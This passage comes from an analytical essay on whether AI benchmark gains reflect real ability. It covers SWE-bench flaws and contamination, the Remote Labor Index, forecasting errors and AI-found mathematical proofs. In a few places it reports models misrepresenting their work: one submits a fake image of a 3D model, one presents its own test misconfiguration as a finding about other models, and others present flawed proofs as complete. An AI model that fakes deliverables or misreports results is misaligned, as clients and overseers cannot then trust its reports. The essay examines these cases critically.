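METR also found weaker evidence that the benchmark exaggerates improvement. Adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but a difference that size could be due to chance (standard error 5.5). When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). In one of the three projects, acceptance rose faster than the automated score.

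METR's results are good evidence that the benchmark overstated how often these models wrote acceptable code, but they don't show whether it overstated how much the models improved. A benchmark that overstates every model's score by the same amount still measures the difference between models correctly. The tests also missed some progress, because the main improvement between Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which the automated score doesn't measure.

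METR does not claim to have found a limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt each, whereas a human programmer usually revises after getting comments, and METR thinks better prompts could fix many of the faults. It also says that benchmarks remain useful for comparing models. The maintainers worked without some of their usual checking software, and the newest model in the study came out in 2025, so the 24-point gap should not be applied to current models.

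### Why OpenAI dropped the benchmark

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published a month before METR's study, gives two reasons for retiring the benchmark. One is that the tests rejected correct code. OpenAI selected 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs, and had at least six experienced engineers review each problem. The reviews found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems.

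In one problem, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the instructions, so a programmer who fixed the fault with a function of any other name would fail. Another problem described one fault, but its tests checked for fixes to three.

If about 82 of the 500 problems are flawed, a model that solved all the others would score roughly 84%. The best published score had reached 80.9%. The 84% ceiling is rough because some flawed problems may still be solvable, but it suggests that a model better at programming could have raised the score only slightly.

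OpenAI's other reason was contamination. A model can pass a flawed test if it already knows what the test requires. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required an option called `edit_only`, which the instructions did not explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that the project had added this option around that time. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark. For some problems, all three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the instructions.

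OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark "no longer reflect meaningful improvements" in real software development. Its evidence is strongest for the last few points, where flawed tests and memorized details matter most. OpenAI did not measure how much of any model's gain came from contamination, and it says the benchmark gave a strong signal of progress when it was new. An early rise from 30% to 60% is better evidence of improved ability than a rise from 75% to 81% in early 2026.

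OpenAI's audit also raises the possibility that METR overestimated the gap. METR assumed that the tests never reject good code, and its maintainers found good code rejected in only one of the 27 problems they checked. OpenAI found far more such cases, but it checked only problems that a strong model kept failing. If the tests reject good code more often than METR's check suggested, METR's acceptance rate for the models was too low and the gap was smaller than 24 points.

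The software around a model also affects its score. In February 2026, the research group Epoch AI upgraded the tools and limits it gives models, and the models it retested did significantly better, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch now labels the benchmark "Flawed". METR had taken its AI-written changes from Epoch's runs, so some of the rejected code may reflect a setup that didn't bring out the models' full ability.

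### Whole jobs instead of test problems

Another approach is to give models complete paid projects. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025. According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index contains 240 projects from freelancers on the platform Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human reviewers compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version.

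| Date | Best system | Projects done to an acceptable standard |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The first two results come from the Center for AI Safety, and Anthropic reported the third when it released the model. With 240 projects, the 95% margin of error around the latest score is about 6 percentage points, so chance cannot explain the rise from about 6 projects to about 99.

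Better models may not account for the whole gain. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says that the July results paired newer models with stronger supporting software. According to the technology site The Decoder, this software included a second AI agent that inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. Claude Fable 5 also had a budget of up to $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models. Running the October models with the same software and budget would show how much of the gain came from the models themselves. That matters to someone who reads the gain as learning, though it may not matter to a client who only wants finished work.

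Human reviewers make the index expensive, and AI reviewers could not replace them. 新智元 reports that automatic judges overstated GPT-5.5's success by nearly three times. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted a fake picture of the finished object, and a reviewer could detect the fake only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its shape.

Even tests of realistic work can give very different results. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* compares the first Remote Labor Index results with those from GDPval, an OpenAI test of professional tasks. Either set of results could be reported as "AI does professional work", but GDPval's reviewers preferred the work of Claude Opus 4.1 to a professional's in 47% of cases, while the best system on the Remote Labor Index completed only 2.5% of its projects. GDPval's instructions spelled out each task in detail, and the tasks needed little outside knowledge.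 The freelance clients behind the Remote Labor Index projects had often left more unsaid. The two tests also used different kinds of work and different standards for success, so it's unclear how much of the gap came from the instructions.

Epoch AI tried a more demanding standard by giving models its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or returned every output if an employee had submitted it, and the missing requirements were often the harder ones, so the average does not show that the models could do 65% of the work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as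 an important finding about the models.

In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. None met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly level on the index. Models that score about the same on a broad mix of benchmarks can therefore perform quite differently in a particular workplace.

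Epoch's test drops tasks once a model can do them, so it always consists of tasks that models fail, which makes complete success hard to see. By October, Claude Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt, so Epoch removed that task and began to automate part of the work. The removed task may be the best evidence in the exercise that a gain had carried over, because Epoch changed how it works as a result.

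Epoch's findings and the rise on the Remote Labor Index are compatible, because one organisation's research and design tasks are a small, unusual sample, and an employer may ask for more than a freelance client does. The index consists of separate commissions with a written brief, so a score of 41.3% doesn't mean that AI can do two-fifths of all remote work. Many remote jobs also involve months of shared projects and conversations that people only partly remember.

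### Do broad gains show general ability?

Fodor (2025) argues in *Line Goes Up?* that benchmark scores are not a reliable guide to a language model's general abilities. Developers build models to score well on known tests, which weakens the connection between those scores and performance on other tasks. Fodor compares this with coaching for an IQ test, which raises people's scores but makes those scores less predictive of how they perform elsewhere. Computers have also long played chess and proved theorems without the general intelligence people use for these tasks, yet benchmark designers tend to assume that a problem requiring insight from people also requires it from a model.

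Fodor puts more weight on tests designed to make models fail. Models' scores fell by 1 to 9 points when researchers changed the names and numbers in school maths problems, and by up to 65 points when they added irrelevant details. Someone who understood the problems should have ignored those details, so Fodor infers that the models relied on superficial patterns that would often fail in real work.

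These failures are good evidence that a model can score high even when its skill is fragile, but weaker evidence that the skill is absent. Fodor likens such tests to the puzzles psychologists use to expose errors in human judgement, and people who fail those puzzles can still reason well elsewhere. Fragility can also decrease. The same irrelevant details lowered the score of o1-preview, an early model trained to reason step by step, by 17 points, far less than the drop for the worst-affected model.

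Fodor also points out that models did about equally well on the hard and easier questions in GPQA, the science benchmark, while human experts outperformed non-experts by a wider margin on the hard ones. This suggests that models answer the questions differently from people, but it does not show that they answer without knowledge. Expecting a model to find the same questions hard would be projecting human difficulty onto it.

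The opposing argument is that a narrow trick cannot raise scores on many different kinds of realistic work. A model might pass a multiple-choice test by spotting patterns in the wrong answers, but that would not help it produce an architectural drawing, an animation and a data analysis that clients would pay for. Practising for a test made up of real work would also come close to learning the job.

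Fodor wrote in February 2025, when reasoning models were new, and saw strong reasons to doubt that they would overcome the earlier problems. The rise on the Remote Labor Index counts against the practical part of that forecast, but it doesn't show whether the models grasp the structure of a task or combine a very large number of useful patterns. The 41.3% should impress anyone who takes "general ability" to mean the capacity to do many kinds of work. Showing that the models reason in a particular way would require other evidence, such as tests with irrelevant details or studies of what happens inside the model.

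Success across varied subjects does not prove a general ability either. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, draws on the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who showed that the same observations always fit several generalisations. A model that solves 200 three-digit sums may be able to add any numbers, or only numbers below 1,000. Ten four-digit sums might help to decide between these, but another 200 three-digit sums won't. Similarly, success in law, mathematics and programming fits both a general ability and one limited to short tasks with clear instructions. Telling them apart requires varying the length of the tasks or the clarity of the instructions, which adding another subject, such as medicine, would not do.

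If models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, a gain on one benchmark is some evidence of improvement elsewhere. Reynolds cites a study by Ilić and Gignac that found this pattern across 591 models and 12 tests. But the pattern may be weakening. In a preliminary analysis by Krakauer, also cited by Reynolds, a single underlying score accounted for 92% of the variation across four benchmarks in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% once reasoning models had arrived. Leading models now have different strengths. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored higher than Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index (166 to 164) but lower on Epoch's software benchmarks alone (164 to 167).

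Fodor is therefore right that a benchmark score alone cannot establish general ability. But after the results of 2026, it is much harder to defend the claim that we learn little about real work from gains on tests that resemble it.

### Sound steps that do not form a chain

People rarely go from a score to a practical conclusion in one step. They may reason that a model does well on legal questions, that lawyers catch most of its mistakes, and that a law firm can therefore rely on the reviewed work. Reynolds uses the term projectibility for whether evidence about observed cases justifies a particular conclusion about new ones. Two such conclusions can each be justified while their combination is not. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the two steps and "Warr" means that the evidence supports a step well enough,

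$$\text{Warr}(C_1) \wedge \text{Warr}(C_2) \not\Rightarrow \text{Warr}(C_2 \circ C_1)$$

A chain of evidence can fail when its studies leave a step untested. In an example from Reynolds, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when it receives the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in drafts from a research tool. A fifth of the final memos could still be seriously wrong, because the tool may overlook a decisive court ruling in one request out of five. Both findings are sound and together seem reassuring, but neither covers this error. The questions did not test searching, and the lawyers checked only the citations in the drafts.

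Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) because the tools searched trusted databases. When Magesh and colleagues tested two leading vendors' tools, both hallucinated on more than 17% of queries.

To avoid this mistake, Reynolds proposes comparing the end of one step with the start of the next on five points: the system, the cases, the working conditions, the outcome and the period. A chain can still fail when all five match. Let $B$ be a system's benchmark score, $D$ whether its draft contains a mistake, and $Z$ whether a mistake remains after review. Then

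$$P(Z \mid B) = \sum_d P(Z \mid D = d, B)\, P(D = d \mid B)$$

A study of drafts can supply the last term, $P(D = d \mid B)$. A study of reviewers usually supplies only $P(Z \mid D)$, their average success across all systems, but the calculation needs their success for systems with that particular score.

Suppose a weak system makes a mistake in 50 of 100 drafts and a strong one in 10 of 100. Reviewers catch 54 of the 60 mistakes, or 90%. If we apply that rate to both systems, we predict that reviewers will miss five of the weak system's mistakes and one of the strong system's. But the weak system's mistakes may be obvious, so that reviewers catch 49 of them, while the strong system's are subtle and reviewers catch only 5. Reviewers then miss one of the weak system's mistakes and five of the strong system's. The prediction ranked the systems in the wrong order even though every figure in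 the two studies was correct.

Software evidence has the same gaps. SWE-bench Verified measures whether an AI's code passes tests, and METR's reviewers judged whether maintainers would accept that code after a single attempt. METR's 2025 productivity trial instead measured how long developers took when they could use AI and correct its work. Because the trial studied people working with AI and measured time, the hours saved can't be calculated from the test scores and acceptance rates of an AI working alone.

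Researchers can link the steps by testing several systems on the same requests, from the first draft to the final result. An organisation that needs a model for one job can test that job directly, as Epoch did with its charts. Such a test supports a decision about that job, but it doesn't show that the benchmark predicted the result or that the model has a general ability. It also covers only the version tested, so the organisation has to test again when the developer replaces that version.

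## Do observers also miss learning that has taken place?

Most of the errors described so far make a model look better than it is, but observers also underrate AI models, either because they expect too little improvement or because they explain away improvement that took place. A reader who knows about leaked questions, low baselines and lucky runs may start to discount every gain.

### Scores that rose faster than forecast

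In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher whose group had built the MATH benchmark, paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on MATH, MMLU and two tests of image and video recognition. The best system then solved 6.9% of the MATH problems. The forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022 and did not expect a score above 50% until 2025. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that the actual June 2022 score was 50.3%. On MMLU the forecasters predicted 57.1%, and the best system got 68%. Both results were far outside the ranges they had thought likely. Progress was also somewhat faster than forecast on video, but slower on images altered to fool the model.

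The forecasters had some bad luck, since the 50.3% result came out on the day of the deadline and the contest website limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt had also paid a team with a strong record to predict the MATH score for 2026, with no limit on the range. That team gave a score above 50.3% only about a one-in-four chance, even with four more years.

Steinhardt suspected that most machine-learning researchers would have done worse. One person had told the group that MATH was pointless because it was far beyond what models could do. This evidence was anecdotal, and the next year's results suggested the opposite. In *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023), AI experts who had entered a formal tournament looked better than superforecasters, people with excellent records on general forecasting questions. Steinhardt thought experts might be more careful when they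 had to write down a number, with some money at stake, than in casual conversation.

That tournament brought together 169 experts and superforecasters in 2022. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares their forecasts with the results on MATH, MMLU, the reading test QuALITY and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. On average, the experts had given those results a probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%.

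These four misses are not independent evidence, because someone who underestimates the general pace of AI will be wrong about all of them.

A score above the forecast also doesn't prove that anyone missed learning, because anything that raises a score can push it past a forecast. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%. The researchers who achieved it had trained GPT-4 to write its solutions step by step in a format that was easier to check, and said this was not meant to teach it new skills. Steinhardt guessed that better step-by-step working had still added about 8 points. Some of that gain may have been elicitation. The olympiad results are better evidence that forecasters underestimated ability, because the problems were new.

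### Forecasts that were too high

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, analysed 69 resolved questions from a contest on the forecasting site Metaculus. The forecasts showed no overall bias towards being too high or too low. They were too low for benchmark scores but too high for computing power and for the number of research papers on particular topics. Prieto notes that some of these other measures have little to do with AI progress. For example, the list of the world's fastest supercomputers mostly covers machines that run scientific simulations.

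Participants in the 2022 tournament also overestimated green technology. They expected machines to remove at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was about 0.01 million. Their low forecasts for AI therefore did not come from a general doubt about new technology.

Forecasts of benchmark scores had improved by 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on a survey of 421 people, most of whom were early in their careers and expected very capable AI soon.

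| Benchmark | Best score at the start, including OpenAI's o3 where reported | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; 1 is the level of a human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
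| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions had held scores down, partly because models had between them solved 87% of the questions. OpenAI's later audit makes that explanation more plausible, since models could have solved some faulty questions by remembering the original fixes. The forecasters may have predicted the models' ability roughly correctly but misjudged the benchmark.

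The same people expected three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but it reached $30.4 billion. Even enthusiasts can underestimate AI, although this group also overestimated public concern about it by a factor of about three. Other enthusiasts have overestimated revenue. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* grades a well-known set of bold predictions from 2024 and finds that the benchmark forecasts came true. But AI revenue had reached at most about $60 billion a year by March 2026, rather than the predicted $100 billion, and the predicted leap in ability had not felt "shocking".

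A more recent panel was also cautious. In spring 2026, experts predicted the longest software task AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives their median answer as 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for an Anthropic model, so almost all the progress the experts expected by December had arrived by 8 May.

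Forecasts of more distant events have moved in the same direction. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median date by which AI researchers expected machines to outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. One revision is no sign of bias, because forecasts should change with new evidence. A long run of revisions in the same direction would be more suspicious, because forecasters who can predict the direction of their next revision should already have changed their forecast.

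### From failed proofs to a gold medal

In March 2025, a team from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT gave leading models the six problems from that year's US mathematical olympiad, within hours of the problems' release. For their paper, *Proof or Bluff?*, experienced judges marked the full proofs, whereas most benchmarks check only the final answer. In the first results, every model averaged less than 5% of the 42 available points. The proofs contained unjustified steps and false assumptions, yet the models usually presented the problem as solved. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which the team added soon afterwards, scored about 24%.

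In July, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an experimental system had solved five of the six problems at the international olympiad. Both systems scored 35 out of 42 points, the minimum for a gold medal.

*Proof or Bluff?* had measured the earlier models reasonably well. The same team tested publicly available models on the international problems in July, and the best, again Gemini 2.5 Pro, got only 13 points, too few for a bronze medal. The paper had also limited its conclusion to "current" models. Readers were mistaken if they took a low score in March as evidence of a permanent limit on this kind of AI.

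Part of the difference came from elicitation. Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had Gemini 2.5 Pro draft a proof, look for errors in it and revise it repeatedly. They reported that this procedure solved five of the six international problems. They marked the proofs themselves, and in the first version of their work they gave the model a hint on two problems. But the model's training had not changed, so it can't explain the gap between 13 points and a near-perfect result on five problems. Public models were already closer to a gold medal than a simple test suggested.

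### Proofs that nobody could have memorised

In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems. These are seven mathematics problems, each with a $1 million prize, and people had solved only one of them in 25 years. The median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027 and 20% by 2030, according to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report from the institute's expert panel.

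Many doubters argued that these problems needed deep new concepts that current AI could not produce. One contrasted the olympiad, where gifted pupils spend an afternoon on problems that known techniques can solve, with problems that "can consume entire careers". This argument was sensible, but it judged how hard the problems would be for AI by how hard they are for people. The president of the institute that awards the prizes was more sceptical still, and had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious.

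In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem about the flow of fluids. The miss is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it looks, since events with a 10% probability happen one time in ten, and some panellists had lowered their forecasts because the prize rules require a wait of at least two years after publication. But more results soon followed.

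On 26 October, OpenAI released a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. This is half of another Millennium problem; the other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with the company's model Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 2 December, Anthropic released a solution by Claude to the invariant subspace problem.

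The invariant subspace problem has a simple version. If someone spins a globe, every point on its axis stays where it is, so the rotation leaves a line inside the space unchanged. As Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) explains, every linear transformation of a complex space with finitely many dimensions has a vector $v$ that it only stretches, shrinks or rotates in place,

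$$Tv = \lambda v$$

so the line through $v$ maps into itself. The open question was whether something similar holds in a Hilbert space, which can have infinitely many dimensions but still has lengths and angles. A line might no longer be available, but there might always be some larger closed subspace $M$, neither zero nor the whole space, with $T(M) \subseteq M$. Claude constructed a transformation that has none.

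The model cannot have recalled this answer. *Universal operators on Banach spaces* (2026) still described the problem as open in November 2026, so the training data could not have contained an accepted solution. The best-known recent attempt, a paper that the mathematician Per Enflo posted in 2023, argued that such a subspace always exists, so recalling it would have misled the model.

Luck is also a poor explanation. A model can guess a multiple-choice answer, but these proofs are in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step. A random argument would have practically no chance of passing, so the null, in the sense used for repeated tests, is close to zero.

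A program can still check a proof of the wrong statement, a risk similar to that of misleading benchmark names. For the invariant subspace problem, a counterexample in a Banach space, which has lengths but need not have angles, would have added little, because Enflo had already constructed one in 1975 (*Normalike operators*, 2026). Go Check Yourself therefore ran the proof through three separate checkers and also examined the formal statement, which does concern Hilbert spaces (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026).

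These proofs are new, so the share of memorised answers, $M$, is zero in the sum that divides a gain into four parts. They don't determine the other three shares. A new proof can combine known methods in a new way, and the models had a great deal to draw on. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *El problema de Navier-Stokes, resuelto* (2026) stresses the years of earlier progress by the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez Zoroa. The five experts who reviewed and accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof said that it did not properly credit the human work it was based on. Human mathematicians build on earlier work too, so this reliance doesn't show that the models learned nothing. But it matters for judging how far their abilities extend beyond what they were trained on.

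People also contributed directly to some of the results. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge describes guiding the search from a simpler setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. That proof shows what an expert and a model can do together. The invariant subspace result is better evidence of what the model can do alone, since Claude found the argument and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and improved the presentation.

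A few successes also don't establish a success rate. If a company tries 200 open problems and solves three, its proofs are as valid as if it had tried only those three, but they support a lower estimate of its chance of solving the next problem. To credit a new model's training for a proof, a researcher would also have to give an older model the same tools, time and human help, because the older model might then find the proof too, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with olympiad problems.

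### Why observers underrate models

Human projection can lower expectations as well as raise them. In 2024, people shared examples of chatbots miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". The mistake mattered to anyone who wanted letters counted, but it was a poor guide to the chatbots' mathematical ability, because language models process text in tokens and do not directly receive individual letters. It looks like evidence that a chatbot's harder work is fake because a person who made the same mistake would be unlikely to prove a theorem. The parents who turned away from a useful chatbot after seeing strange mistakes made a similar inference.

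Observers may also change what they count as success. After computers beat the best chess players, many people decided that chess did not require intelligence. This can be a reasonable conclusion, because a program that wins at chess but can do nothing else shows that chess does not require general intelligence. It becomes a bias if people raise the standard only after a model has met it. A clear rule set in advance avoids suspicion of this bias. After the June 2023 deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code scored 84.3% on MATH, and readers commenting on *AI forecasting two years in* discussed whether such scores should count. In early 2022, a comment on one Metaculus question had ruled out calculators, but another question on the site may not have included that rule.

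The unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a harder case. It runs to 17 million lines of code, and Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof checkers. Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). A mathematician who wants to understand why the hypothesis is true can fairly find this disappointing, but would be mistaken to conclude that the model had not solved the problem.

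Samuel Bowman described another cause in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022). Researchers who want to counter hype sometimes cite failures of old systems as if they applied to current ones. One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added a distracting sentence to reading passages and found that the average score of sixteen systems fell from 75% to 36%. Later papers still cited this as a weakness of language systems in general, although newer models coped much better. Bowman warned that such claims damage researchers' credibility and leave society less prepared for AI that works well.

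AI now changes so quickly that a result can be out of date before it is published. Anyone who cites METR's 2025 slowdown as evidence about the tools of late 2026 makes the mistake Bowman described. Sometimes a report is out of date within hours. On 21 November, Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reported the Riemann proof as a claim, and independent mathematicians announced the same day that the proof had passed their checks.

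In their paper on anthropocentric bias, Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf distinguish two errors. One is to assume that a model lacks an ability because it failed a test, when something else about the test got in its way, as anxiety can for a student. The other is to dismiss a successful method because people would not use it.

One example comes from experiments on sentences that contain other sentences, such as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old." Language models did badly on some of these, and worse than people. But only the people had received instructions and practice. When the researcher Andrew Lampinen gave a model a few examples first, it did as well as people or better. The original comparison had therefore measured differences in preparation as well as in grammar.

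The claim that a test was unfair needs its own evidence, because someone determined to defend a model can always suggest another obstacle. Lampinen provided that evidence by removing an obstacle and showing that performance improved. If performance had stayed poor, it would have been more likely that the model lacked the ability.

### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study of models trained to reason at length before answering. The researchers tested the models on four puzzles that they could make steadily harder. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with $n$ disks takes $2^n - 1$ moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for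 ten.

The reasoning models did better than ordinary ones on puzzles of medium difficulty, but the accuracy of both fell to zero once the puzzles became hard enough. Near that level of difficulty, the reasoning models began to reason less, although they had room to continue. Giving them the correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped. Many readers took the study as proof that such models do not really reason.

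In a reply called *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written with the model Claude Opus, Alex Lawsen argued that practical limits in the tests had been mistaken for failures of reasoning. The largest Hanoi puzzles needed answers longer than the models could write. Some versions of another puzzle, in which pairs of people cross a river, had no solution. When Lawsen asked models for a short program that would solve the Hanoi puzzle, they could write one. After the reply had spread widely, Lawsen explained that it had begun as a joke and contained errors.

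The point about impossible puzzles was correct, and failing them is not evidence about reasoning. The length limit explains much less, because the models were already failing at around ten disks. A ten-disk solution takes roughly 10,000 tokens, at about ten tokens per move, and the models had 64,000. The program is also weak evidence, because solutions to the Tower of Hanoi appear in many programming textbooks and a model could have memorised one.

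A sudden collapse is also compatible with a steady skill. If a model makes each move correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others, its chance of a perfect solution is

$$P(\text{solved}) = p^{\,2^n-1}$$

With $p = 99.9\%$, the chance of making every move correctly is 77% for eight disks, 36% for ten and under 2% for twelve. The model's accuracy on each move stays the same, but its score falls from good to almost zero. This cannot be the whole explanation, since it doesn't account for the models reasoning less on harder puzzles. An error rate of one in a thousand is also still a real limitation for someone who needs a thousand correct steps.

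Other evidence from Shojaee and colleagues is harder to dismiss. One model could make around a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, yet it failed a solvable river-crossing puzzle that needed only 11. They suggested the model had seen fewer examples of the river puzzle in training. If so, its success on the Tower of Hanoi overstated its general skill at planning.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a later paper by Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, repeated parts of the study. Models struggled with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks even when they could solve it in stages, so the length of the answers was not the only problem. But they solved river puzzles with more than a hundred pairs when a solution existed. The original study had found a real weakness in carrying out long procedures, but it had also counted some failures caused by its own design. Neither result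 justifies saying that the models' reasoning was an illusion.

### Do sceptics and enthusiasts make the same mistake?

In the forecasting records, people's errors do not neatly follow their hopes, as they should if motivated reasoning explained most of these errors. Enthusiasts would then overestimate progress and sceptics would underestimate it. In the 2025 survey, people who expected very capable AI by 2030 gave higher benchmark forecasts than those who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-term questions was unrelated to how dangerous people thought AI would be.

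These comparisons could easily miss a bias. Most people in the 2025 survey were optimistic about AI's abilities, so there were few real sceptics to compare them with. People also make forecasts before they see the evidence, while motivated reasoning should do most harm when they interpret a result they already have. The German experiments on AI statistics are closer to that situation, and participants' attitudes did distort their reading of the statistics, but they were not specialists.

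A simple rule of probability offers a better test. Let $H$ be the claim that a model can reason through unfamiliar puzzles, and $E$ the event that it solves a new one. Before the test, a person's confidence must equal the average of what it would be after each result:

$$P(H) = P(H\mid E)\,P(E) + P(H\mid \neg E)\,P(\neg E)$$

Suppose a sceptic gives $H$ a probability of 30% and the model a 30% chance of solving the puzzle. If a failure would lower the sceptic's confidence in $H$ to 20%, a success must raise it to about 53%. Sceptics break this rule if they treat failure as proof that models cannot reason but would have attributed success to memorisation, and enthusiasts break it if they treat success as proof of reasoning but would have blamed failure on the format.

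An experimenter could check both groups by describing the Apple puzzles before anyone ran them and asking each person how likely success was. Half the participants would then say what they would conclude from success, and the other half what they would conclude from failure, because people who see both questions may notice the inconsistency and correct it. If both groups broke the rule by similar amounts in opposite directions, they would share a bias. If only one group broke it, the other would have a better claim to be following the evidence.

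## Which methods make judgements of AI progress more accurate?

Sceptics and enthusiasts could both guard against these mistakes by listing the possible explanations for a gain, giving each a probability, and working out what each predicts for the next test. Other methods prompt people to question their own interpretation, limit what a team can change after it sees its results, or put many benchmarks on one scale. Most of the evidence for these methods comes from psychology, medicine and forecasting, because few researchers have tried them on machine-learning results.

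### A ten-point gain worked through

In a hypothetical example, a model's score on a 200-question benchmark rises from 60% to 70% after training, but the developer also changed the prompt. A researcher estimates a 40% probability that the gain came from general learning, 30% from elicitation by the new prompt, 20% from contamination and 10% from a lucky run.

The researcher then writes 150 new questions of the same kind and tests each model with its original prompt. The gain is only 2 points, with a standard error of about 4. General learning should have produced a gain of about 10 points, and so should better elicitation, because the old model still had the worse prompt. Contamination or luck should have produced a gain of about zero, because the new questions could not have leaked and luck should not repeat.

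If explanation $k$ predicts a gain of $m_k$ points, the relative likelihood of seeing 2 points is

$$L_k = \exp\left(-\frac{(2-m_k)^2}{2\times 4^2}\right)$$

This comes to 0.135 for a prediction of 10 and 0.882 for a prediction of zero. Bayes' rule then multiplies each starting probability by its likelihood and divides by the total:

$$P(k \mid 2\text{ points}) = \frac{P(k)\,L_k}{\sum_j P(j)\,L_j}$$

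For general learning, that is 0.40 × 0.135 / 0.359, or about 15%.

| Explanation | Probability before the fresh test | Predicted gain | Probability after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| General learning | 40% | 10 points | 15% |
| Elicitation | 30% | 10 points | 11% |
| Contamination | 20% | 0 points | 49% |
| Lucky run | 10% | 0 points | 25% |

Contamination is now the most likely explanation, but its probability is no higher than 50%. The odds of learning against elicitation are still four to three after the fresh test, because both explanations predicted the same result.

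The researcher can choose the next test by calculating how much each option is likely to reveal. Suppose each test is precise enough to tell a 10-point gain from none, and let $p$ be the combined probability of the explanations that predict 10 points. The expected information, in bits, is

$$H = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is highest, at 1 bit, when the test divides the remaining probability in half.

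| Next test | Explanations that predict 10 points | $p$ | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
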